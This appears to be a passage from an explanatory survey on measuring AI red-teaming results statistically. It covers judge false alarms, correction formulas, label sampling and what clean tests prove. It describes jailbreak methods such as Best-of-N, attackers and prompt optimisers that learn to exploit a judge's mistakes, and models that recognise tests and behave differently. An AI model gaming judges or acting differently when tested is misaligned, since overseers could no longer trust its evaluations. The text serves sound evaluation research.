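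The researchers rated 2,370 responses themselves. Hired labellers, who first had to pass a quiz of ten examples, rated the rest. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with the labellers 95% of the time on whether a response was harmful.

People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses as harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but its counts fit its remark that responses became scarcer as the harm rating rose.)

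The researchers then tried four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. On responses to unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the score cutoff for calling a response harmful would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, and guessing would give 0.5.

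The title's claim about a coin flip is too broad. One judge had flagged all of these responses, rightly or wrongly, so the sample contained few of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. If 950 of 1,000 responses are obvious refusals and a judge guesses on the other 50, its overall accuracy is still 97.5%. But an ASR counts flagged responses, so the result is a serious problem for anyone who reports one without checking what the judge flagged.

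Judge errors distort the results of some attacks more than others. Best-of-N (BoN) makes random changes to the characters of a request, sends many versions, and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In this study it sent up to 10,000 versions of each request. Suppose a model always refuses, and a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 as harmful. The chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5% after 100 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000, so BoN would appear to have broken the model even though it refused every time.

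To correct for this, the paper multiplies each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In its main example, BoN had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest afterwards.

Multiplying the share of responses that a judge flags by its precision, the share of those flags that are real failures, corrects for false alarms but not for missed failures. In the GCG experiment, the HarmBench classifier flagged 3.2% of responses with a precision of 82%, which gives a failure rate of 2.6%, well below the 4.6% that the annotator found. *A Coin Flip for Safety* could not measure missed failures because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed.

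The paper also sensibly recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before declaring success. With a precision of 22%, one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real failure. If the errors were independent, five flagged responses would have a 71% chance of including at least one real failure. The errors often won't be independent, since a model that gives the same odd but harmless answer every time can keep setting off the same false alarm.

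Adding more judges is a weaker remedy. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. A judge was also considerably less accurate than usual on responses that all the others got wrong. On the 41 requests where the judges were most accurate, their average accuracy was 70%. Part of that improvement comes from the selection itself, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. A test limited to easily judged requests also leaves out harms that an attacker may care about.

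### How an attacker learns the judge's mistakes

An attacker that earns its reward from a judge does not learn to cause failures as such. It learns to get responses flagged. For an input *x* with elicitation probability *p*(*x*), the chance of a flag is

TPR · *p*(*x*) + FPR(*x*) · (1 − *p*(*x*)).

TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates, and FPR can vary with the kind of response. An attacker can raise the total by finding inputs that cause more failures or inputs whose harmless responses the judge mislabels as failures.

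When failures are scarce, an attacker can earn reward much more easily from the judge's false alarms than from real failures. Suppose one prompt makes the target fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the judge catches 85% of failures. Another prompt never causes a failure but leads to rambling answers, and the judge flags 5% of them. If the judge makes no false alarms on the first prompt, the second prompt earns a reward almost 600 times as often. Training will therefore teach the attacker to write more prompts like the second.

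The toxic nonsense from Casper and colleagues' attacker and the polite answers scored as toxic in curiosity-driven red teaming were probably signs of this. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human harm ratings did not rise as the attacks were optimised further. But the raters saw only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, which may have hidden an increase in compliance.

The same thing happens outside red teaming. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrites an AI agent's prompt to raise its score. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the program changed the prompt so that the agent began every explanation with a standard preamble full of them. The scores rose although the explanations were no better. The judge had seemed well tuned because it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories of code, but it matched them only 51.9% of the time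 across the full set of 54 repositories.

Developers can block mistakes they anticipate. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI rewards its attacker model according to how close the target's answer comes to a maximally harmful one, and applies two filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the target to translate or reformat it. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble plausible user conversations. Both filters deal with known tricks, so a tester still has to look for new ones.

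Using one judge for the search and another for the final score would help, but researchers often don't. *Red-TTT* (2026) takes its main reward from the HarmBench classifier and reports success with a HarmBench-based evaluation. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) uses the same GPT-4o judge to guide its search and to score every method, arguing that this gives no method an advantage. The judge does treat all responses alike, but only the attack that searched against it could have adapted to its mistakes.

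An older comparison had the same problem in reverse. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* trained a simple baseline attacker on the score from OpenAI's moderation classifier, then used the same classifier to grade all the attacks. This would tend to inflate the baseline's results.

### From the flagged share to the true failure rate

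A judge can flag a response in two ways. It can catch a real failure, which happens in a share TPR · α of all responses if α is the true failure rate. Or it can raise a false alarm on an acceptable response, which happens in a share FPR · (1 − α). The expected success rate is the sum:

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

The formula explains the example from Chouldechova and colleagues in which two equally unsafe models score 60% and 46%. The judge's true and false positive rates are 90% and 30% on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second.

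To work backwards, expand the right-hand side to FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α, subtract FPR, and divide:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The correction requires a judge that flags failures more often than acceptable responses, since its denominator is zero if the two rates are equal.

A judge with a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.05 might flag 8% of responses. The corrected failure rate would then be (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 3.75%, less than half the observed rate. Out of 10,000 responses, 375 would be failures. The judge would catch about 319 of them and wrongly flag about 481 of the 9,625 acceptable responses, for a total of 800 flags.

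The correction can also go the other way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that raw scores overestimate low rates and underestimate high ones. False alarms and misses cancel when the true failure rate equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 25% for the judge above. Most safety-tuned models have failure rates well below that, so the judge's raw scores overestimate them.

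*ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long jailbreaking conversations, applies the formula to a high observed success rate, averaging 70.6%. The judge's false positive rate is 12% and its miss rate is 15%. The paper gives the corrected rate as about 70%, but its own figures give 0.586 / 0.73, or about 80%. The mistake makes the judge's errors seem to have almost no effect, when they lowered the measured success rate by about 10 percentage points.

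The formula describes the share of individual responses. If a goal counts as achieved when any of 30 responses succeeds, error rates for goals must be estimated separately. With a false positive rate of 5% per response and independent errors, a model that never failed would appear to fail on 79% of goals.

### When nearly every flag is a false alarm

The calculation above assumed that the judge's error rates were known exactly. Suppose instead that we estimate the false positive rate from only 100 acceptable responses, of which the judge flagged 5. The 95% interval is then about 1.6% to 11.3%. If the false positive rate is 1.6%, an observed failure rate of 8% implies a true rate of about 7.6%. If the false positive rate is 8% or more, false positives alone could account for everything the judge flagged, and the true rate could be zero. So even with the true positive rate fixed at 85%, the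 observed 8% is compatible with any true rate from 0 to about 7.6%.

Rarer failures make this worse. If the true rate is 0.1%, the same judge flags 0.085% of responses correctly and 4.995% by mistake, so only about 1.7% of its flags are real. The measured failure rate would be 5.08%, compared with 5.00% for a model that never fails. For half the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.085%, or fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 acceptable responses. None of the eight judges in the GCG experiment had a false positive rate near that low.

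*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries of an assignment, has a sensible way of limiting the effect of judge errors. It first counts violations that a program can verify, then uses a language-model judge for the remaining cases. The judge flags too many cases, so the paper reports the verified violations as a lower bound and the judge's count alongside it. It treats the corrected figure as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much the conclusion depends on the judge's errors.

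### Where to spend a few hundred human labels

A tester with a limited budget might label only flagged responses, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. This measures precision with few labels and finds failures to study, but it doesn't show how many failures the judge missed, so a judge with a low true positive rate can look excellent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge for customer-transaction agents that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge flags no responses, the tester has learned almost nothing about the failure rate.

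The remedy is to sample the unflagged responses too, and weight the results. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sets out the general method. Divide the responses into groups, label a random sample from each, and multiply each group's failure rate by its share of all responses. With two groups, the estimate is

α = (share flagged × failure rate among flagged) + (share unflagged × failure rate among unflagged).

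Suppose the tester can label only 400 of the earlier 10,000 responses, 800 of which were flagged. A random sample would contain about 15 failures and estimate the failure rate with a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. If the tester labels 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses instead, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, and the sample contains about 80 failures. Only about one of those would come from the unflagged group, which has about 56 missed failures among 9,200 responses. Labelling about 260 unflagged and 140 flagged responses would reduce the error slightly further.

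The human labels supply the estimate and the judge only sorts the responses, so this method doesn't need the judge's error rates or assume that they are the same everywhere. Finer groups can save more labels if the judge is reliable on some kinds of response and poor on others. In simulations in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), however, uneven sampling reduced the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%, and only when the judge predicted human ratings well in one group and badly in the other.

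A judge's error rates can differ between models, so measuring them once and using them for every model can give badly wrong failure rates, as it did in the GCG experiment. Pooled over both models, the HarmBench classifier had a true positive rate of 56% and a false positive rate of 0.6%. Correcting with those rates gives failure rates of 6.9% for Llama 2 and 2.4% for Llama 3, but the rates from human labels were 4.2% and 5.0%. The uncorrected rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, so the correction widened a false difference between the models from 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

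*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains how using one set of judge error rates to correct two models' scores biases the comparison if the judge's error rates differ between the models. This bias is divided by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR), so a weak judge magnifies it. In simulations, a large enough difference in error rates made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one. On real exam questions, a shared correction in one case put the wrong model ahead, with an interval that excluded the true difference. These tests measured correctness rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety judgements.

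Judges' error rates can differ between safety tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another judge flagged responses that contained only an end-of-text marker. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack.

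The labels should also come from the final attack's outputs. An attacker that has learned a judge's mistakes produces more responses the judge gets wrong, so a false positive rate measured on ordinary responses would be too low.

### Testing against a limit with an imperfect judge

A developer may want to know only whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that combines a small set of human labels with a large set of judge verdicts. The test starts by assuming that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the judge flags too few responses for that to be plausible.

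In a made-up example, people label 500 random responses and find 20 failures. The judge catches 17 of the 20 (85%) and flags 24 of the 480 acceptable responses (5%). It then flags 8% of another 10,000 responses. The developer's limit, *L*, is 5%.

1. Convert the limit into a flag rate. A model that failed exactly 5% of the time would have TPR · *L* + FPR · (1 − *L*) = 9.0% of its responses flagged.
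2. Work out the uncertainty. The variance is the sum of three parts. The first is *q*(1 − *q*) / 10,000, where *q* is the 9.0% from the first step. The second is *L*² · TPR(1 − TPR) / 20, for the uncertainty about the true positive rate. The third is (1 − *L*)² · FPR(1 − FPR) / 480, for the false positive rate.
3. Subtract 1.645 standard deviations, for a 5% risk of wrongly certifying the model. This lowers the threshold from 9.0% to about 7.2%.
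4. Compare. The judge flagged 8%, which is above the threshold, so the model doesn't pass.

If the developer had treated the judge's error rates as exact, the threshold would have been 8.5% and the model would have passed. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate the error rates the "oracle gap". In this example, estimating the false positive rate accounts for nearly four fifths of the variance, so collecting more judge verdicts would barely help.

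The method also isn't always better than ignoring the judge. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when it is, and the judge in this example doesn't meet it. At a true failure rate of 3.75%, the judge's false positive rate would have to be below about 1.8% for the method to be more sensitive than a test based on the 500 human labels alone. This is because the judge-based test uses the human labels only to learn about the judge, and doesn't use the fact that 20 of the 500 responses were failures. The condition becomes harder to meet as the model gets safer.

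The test assumes that both sets are independent random samples from the same source, that the human labels are correct, and that the developer chose the judge using other data. On two collections of offensive comments and a set of chatbot responses, the test kept the rate of wrong certifications near the intended 5%. When the judge was good, it also beat a test that used only human labels. But the guarantee includes an error term that shrinks only as the number of labelled failures grows, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be poor when failures are rare. Even twenty labelled failures is a small sample, and testers may find none in a safety-tuned model.

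### Combining human and automatic labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. In one version, PPI++, the estimate is

human failure rate + *λ* · (flag rate on the large set − flag rate on the labelled set).

In the same example, people found failures in 4.0% of the labelled responses, and the judge flagged 8.2% of the same responses and 8.0% of the large set. The labelled sample seems to contain slightly more suspicious responses than the large set, so the estimate should be lower than 4.0%. The weight *λ* depends on how well the judge's verdicts track the human ones, and the best value here is about 0.4. That gives 4.0% − 0.4 × (8.2% − 8.0%) ≈ 3.9%.

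The 10,000 judge verdicts are equivalent to roughly 200 extra human labels in this case, a small gain from so many verdicts. But a poor judge does less harm here than in the correction formula, because *λ* shrinks towards zero and leaves the human estimate. The method also usually outperformed the noisy hypothesis test in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Fiedler notes that it generally needs human labels from each model under test, which a careful tester should collect anyway.

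Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, tried to get more from the same labels by limiting how inaccurate they assumed the judge could be. Their method estimates the failure rate and both of the judge's error rates together, choosing the combination that makes all the observed counts most probable. It keeps the error rates within ranges based on the human labels. With 17 failures caught and 3 missed, the true positive rate must be between about 72% and 91%; with 24 false alarms in 480, the false positive rate must be between about 4.0% and 6.4%. These are 75% credible intervals, narrower than usual, so the true rates will fairly often lie outside them. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for less random error.

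Their method had up to about 9% lower mean squared error than PPI++ and similar methods on offensive comments and on responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. A version that groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were scarcest. Both gains are for estimates of a single failure rate. The ranges come from the same human labels that the estimate uses, a case the paper's theory doesn't cover.

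When failures are rare, it is more important to measure a judge's false positive rate accurately than its true positive rate. An error in the assumed false positive rate biases the estimated failure rate (1 − α) / α times as much as an equal error in the assumed true positive rate, where α is the actual failure rate. That factor is about 26 at a failure rate of 3.75% and 999 at 0.1%. The false positive rate is also the easier of the two to measure, because acceptable responses are plentiful.

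Missed failures remain the harder problem. If the labelled sample contains no failures, the 75% range for the true positive rate comes entirely from the method's starting assumption and runs from 12.5% to 87.5%.

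## Statistical theory: what a test with no failures shows

If a safety-tuned model completes a test without a failure, the strength of that result as evidence of safety depends on the number of requests and on how rare a failure the testers are worried about. This is true even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### The rule of three

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave doctors this rule in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths or even complications in their keyhole operations.

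The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. A model with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For the 520 requests in AdvBench, the bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174. For 2,100 requests, it is 0.14%. Some researchers use a two-sided interval with 2.5% error at each end, which raises the bound for 520 requests to 0.71%, so a report should state which interval it uses.

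The bound applies only to whatever the testers sampled. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of interval for repeated responses to one fixed prompt. In that case, 520 clean responses put an upper bound on the probability that the prompt elicits a harmful response, but provide no information about other prompts. The bound also depends on the sampling settings. In the paper's example, the model gave no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

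The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests, not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 0.57%. To calculate that probability, a tester needs a prior, which states how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible, the 95% limit after 520 clean requests is still about 0.57%. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.37%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that supposedly neutral priors can conflict in this way when there are no events to count. It recommends basing the prior on available information, which for a new model might include its predecessor's failure rate.

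It also warns that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose one model had no failures in 100 requests and another had 40 in 2,000. Their 95% upper bounds are about 3.0% and 2.6%, so a developer who compared the bounds would choose the second model. But if every failure rate was considered equally likely before testing, there is an 87% chance that the first model's rate is below 2%, the rate observed for the second.

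### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) starts from two hypotheses about a model's failure rate. The model has either an elevated rate *p*ᵤ or an acceptable rate *p*ₛ = *r* · *p*ᵤ. Most of the examples use *r* = 0.5 because, according to Kaur, a halved failure rate is the most common claim in safety reports.

The evidence from a clean result is its likelihood ratio, the probability of that result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

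Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*.

Suppose the two failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and the test has 520 prompts. A model with the higher rate has a 59.4% chance of passing without a failure, and a model with the lower rate has a 77.1% chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should lower their probability for the higher rate only from 50% to 44% after a test with no failures.

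The chance of seeing no failures falls quickly as the test grows, but it can stay high even in very large tests if failures are rare.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | nearly 0 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

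To find the number of prompts for a given standard of evidence, choose the largest acceptable likelihood ratio, *τ*, and solve for *n*:

*n* ≥ ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)] ≈ −ln *τ* / [*p*ᵤ(1 − *r*)].

A tenfold shift in the odds means *τ* = 0.1. For an elevated rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, the approximation gives 2.303 / 0.005, or about 461 prompts, and the exact formula gives 458. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the same shift takes about a hundred times as many prompts.

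| What a clean result should achieve | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Be less than 5% likely at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

Kaur derives the standard, *τ*, from the costs of being wrong. If releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as costly as delaying a safe one, and *O* is the odds of the elevated rate before the test, then *τ* = 1/(*L* · *O*). A regulator who sets *L* at 100 and starts from even odds needs the test to reduce those odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 prompts at the 1% rate. If earlier evidence had reduced the odds to one to nine, about 478 prompts would be enough. People who disagree about the earlier evidence will therefore disagree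 about how large the test should be.

The number of prompts needed also depends on the choice of *r*. At an elevated rate of 1%, a tenfold shift takes 230 prompts if the acceptable rate is zero, 458 if it is 0.5%, and about 2,300 if it is 0.9%. A developer can use the table to find how many prompts are needed only after somebody has decided which two rates to tell apart.

Comparing two models is harder still. In Kaur's simulations, one model failed 1% of the time and the other 0.5%, and each received 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. A standard significance test detected the difference in only 22.6% of runs. Detecting it in 80% of runs would take about 3,679 prompts per model. AdvBench is therefore large enough to show that a model probably fails less than 1% of the time, but much too small to show that it fails half as often as its predecessor.

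Kaur, the only author of this preprint, describes its mathematics as elementary, and anyone can check the formulas by hand. Choosing which failure rates to put into them is much harder. The paper assumes rates based on sparse published estimates and applies the same rates to eight quite different test suites, including one that measures over-refusal and one that is a multiple-choice quiz. The comparison shows what suites of those sizes could show at an assumed rate, but it doesn't measure which suite is better.

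### Failures too rare for any feasible test

The sample-size formula also gives the lowest failure rate at which a clean test of at most *N* prompts can meet the standard:

*p*ₘᵢₙ ≈ −ln *τ* / [*N*(1 − *r*)].

With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a test can shift the odds twofold only if the elevated rate is above about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, and tenfold only if it is above one in 22,000. For rarer failures, Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger test sets. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate of any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is below these thresholds, since nobody has measured those rates well.

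The limit of 100,000 looks somewhat arbitrary. Hu and colleagues generated 280,000 requests for Jailbreak-Zero, so a large developer could clearly run more than 100,000 prompts. It would be much harder to make that many prompts independent of one another, or to find a judge with few enough false alarms.

A stricter failure criterion can move a category above the limit, because it counts more responses as failures and so raises *p*. Kaur treats this as a way to learn more from a test. But if the tester counts borderline responses as failures, a clean result is evidence about borderline responses, and it supports a claim about severe ones only if the two kinds of failure tend to occur in the same models.

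### One failure compared with none

Suppose the test produces exactly one failure. Its likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/*r*) · [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^(*n* − 1).

The first factor is 2 when *r* = 0.5, because each failure is twice as likely under the higher rate. The second factor comes from the other *n* − 1 prompts, which the model handled safely. These are the odds after a 520-prompt test for someone who started from even odds. They were converted from Kaur's figures and formulas.

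| Rates compared | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.27% and 0.13% | 2 to 1 for the lower rate | Even |
| 0.13% and 0.07% | 1.4 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.4 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

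One failure and a clean result change the odds equally when the elevated rate is about 0.13%. Below that rate, one failure changes them more. Serious, rare failures are usually in this range, which supports the common intuition that one bad response outweighs hundreds of good ones. The threshold depends on the size of the test, and is about 0.0007% for 100,000 prompts.

Kaur also emphasises the opposite case, in which a clean result is the stronger evidence. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, however, because a model that failed 1% of the time would average 5.2 failures in 520 prompts. When one failure instead favours the elevated rate, a clean result is the stronger evidence only if that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

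One failure can also show whether the model is capable of the behaviour at all. If a tester reproduces a failure using a procedure with a 5% chance of a false positive, the result favours the hypothesis that the model is capable of it by up to 20 to 1. A clean test barely changes the odds, because a model that could produce the behaviour very rarely would usually pass too. Kaur warns against comparing the 20 to 1 ratio with the ratios for failure rates, because they concern different hypotheses.

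### Similar prompts

All these calculations treat every prompt as an independent trial. Real test sets often contain families of prompts made from one template or seed, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the average size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With *m* = 25 and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample is only 29% of the nominal one, and 520 prompts are worth about 153. Even families of ten with the same correlation nearly halve the sample.

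Kaur cautions against putting this effective size into the formula for the exact bound, because the design effect describes the variance of an average and is only a rough guide to the chance of seeing no failures. A beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate, is more appropriate. For example, suppose a model passes 500 prompts in 20 families of 25, again with *ρ* = 0.1. The rule of three, applied as if the prompts were independent, gives a bound of 0.6%. Using the effective sample size gives 2.0%, and the beta-binomial model gives about 1.2%. If all the prompts in a family always had the same result, the test would amount to 20 trials and the bound would be 14%.

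If a test finds some failures, the tester can estimate *ρ* by checking whether those failures fall in the same families. A test with no failures doesn't provide this information, so the tester has to use a value from another test or assume a cautious one. This makes test sets generated from a few seeds especially hard to interpret.

### Claude 2: four of 328 prompts

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how the unit of counting affects a result. Gizmodo reported that the company had tried 328 harmful prompts, including known jailbreaks, and that the model had given a harmful response in four cases. But according to Kaur, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and counted the prompts for which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal.

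Four of 328 prompts is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. This is a useful estimate of how often a prompt of this kind produces at least one harmful response in five tries. The share of responses that were harmful matters more to a user who asks once, but Kaur says it can't be calculated from the published figures because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between four and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were affected, so the failures were clustered. Dividing four by 1,640 would give the lowest possible rate, and treating the responses as independent would make that rate look far more precise than it is.

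Later disclosures don't seem to have been much clearer. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine documents described how the trials depended on one another. Developers already have this information when they run a test, so reporting it would take them little effort.

### Adaptive campaigns

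Human red teams and search programs don't work from a fixed list of prompts, but adapt each attempt to the last response. Kaur extends the argument to such campaigns by replacing the model's failure rate with two properties of the test procedure:

- *q*₁ is the chance that a campaign finds a failure in a model with elevated risk.
- *q*₀ is the chance that it finds one in a model with acceptable risk.

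After *n* independent campaigns that find nothing, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*. Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models (*q*₁) and 10% of acceptable ones (*q*₀). One unsuccessful campaign gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, which shifts the odds ninefold towards safety, and two shift them 81-fold. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts for the ninefold shift if the elevated rate were 0.1%.

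Another red team might also succeed against 90% of unsafe models, but against 85% of acceptable ones. Five unsuccessful campaigns by this team would shift the odds only 7.6-fold, less than one unsuccessful campaign by the first team. If both rates were 90%, an unsuccessful campaign would provide no evidence. These numbers are illustrations, and Kaur doesn't measure either rate for any real procedure.

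An attack's success rate on unsafe models alone can't show how strongly a failed attack suggests that a model is safe. Some attacks with high success rates may provide almost no evidence of safety when they fail. Best-of-N, for example, sends so many versions of a request that its judge's false alarms could make it appear to succeed against almost any model, including safe ones.

To use the formula, testers need both rates. They can estimate *q*₁ by running the procedure on models with known failures. The rate for acceptable models, *q*₀, is harder to estimate because testers must first establish that a model is acceptable, which is usually the purpose of the test. When they can't estimate *q*₀, they can use an upper limit on it, which understates the evidence from a campaign that finds no failures.

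They also have to count campaigns correctly. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the previous one, has completed one trial. If the expert started with a bad idea, all 100 prompts may share the same flaw. A second trial requires another operator or a new random seed, with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur thinks people are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting individual prompts. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, treating 100 prompts as 100 trials would turn a factor of 9 into 9¹⁰⁰, which implies an absurd degree of certainty.

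### Can adaptive search escape the limit?

Kaur's limit for rare failures assumes roughly independent trials, and adaptive search is designed to break that assumption. The number of prompts a fixed test needs grows in proportion to 1/*p*. The limit would change if an adaptive method needed substantially fewer attempts than a fixed test as failures became rarer. Kaur calls whether such a method exists the most important open question for the theory.

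There is already evidence that search can work better than random sampling for showing that a failure exists. Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible responses to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. Their program uses patterns in the model's internal activity to explore branches likely to become harmful, then multiplies the model's token probabilities to get the probability of each harmful response it finds. If it finds two harmful responses with probabilities of 2 in a billion and 3 in a billion, the probability that the prompt elicits a harmful response is at least 5 in a billion. Random sampling would take about 200 million responses, on average, to produce one of the two.

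The result is a guaranteed minimum, because any harmful branches the program missed can only add to the total. For the same reason, it can't show that a prompt is safe. The method needs access to the model's internals and assumes that a response stays harmful once it becomes harmful. That assumption is reasonable for working bomb instructions, but a fake news story might stop counting as a failure if the model ended by saying it was untrue.

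It is less clear whether an adaptive search that finds no failures can provide evidence of safety with similarly little testing. Software engineers have studied a close parallel in fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that a fuzzer's results are independent when it ignores feedback from the program, but not when earlier results guide later inputs. With such guidance, the chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that formulas designed for non-adaptive testing substantially underestimate the remaining risk in adaptive campaigns. An engineer who relied on these formulas might stop far too early, because reaching the intended level of safety could take a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

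The same mistake is possible with language models. An attacker might have no chance of success in its first 2,900 attempts and then learn enough to succeed 1% of the time. It would have a 37% chance of finding nothing in the next 100 attempts. If so, someone who applied the rule of three to all 3,000 attempts would put the failure rate below 0.1%, although the next attempt would have a 1% chance of success.

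In *STADS* (2018), the distortion was greatest in the first 12 hours of fuzzing and shrank as discoveries slowed, which is somewhat reassuring. But a fuzzer can record which parts of a program's code each input reaches, and language models have no obvious equivalent. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) uses such records to put an upper limit on the risk of an undiscovered bug, on the reasoning that the next input can't be more likely to reveal a new bug than to reach code that no earlier input reached. Testers of language models would have to sort responses or failures into kinds themselves.

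*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses that problem for new kinds of failure. One of its baselines is the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If six kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 random sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 0.6%. The 95% bound adds 16 percentage points to that estimate, and still adds 1.6 points after 100,000 sessions, so it is a very loose guarantee against new kinds of failure. The bound also assumes random sessions, so applying it to an adaptive search requires some correction.

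Kaur gives one reason to expect that adaptive search will not overcome the limit. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, every attempt is affected, so adding more attempts can't remove the problem. Kaur concedes that this is not a proof. The effect on an individual campaign could still be large. If recognising the test reduced *q*₁ from 0.9 to 0.2 while *q*₀ stayed at 0.1, an unsuccessful campaign would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.1 instead of nine.

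## Experiments that estimate how often rare failures occur

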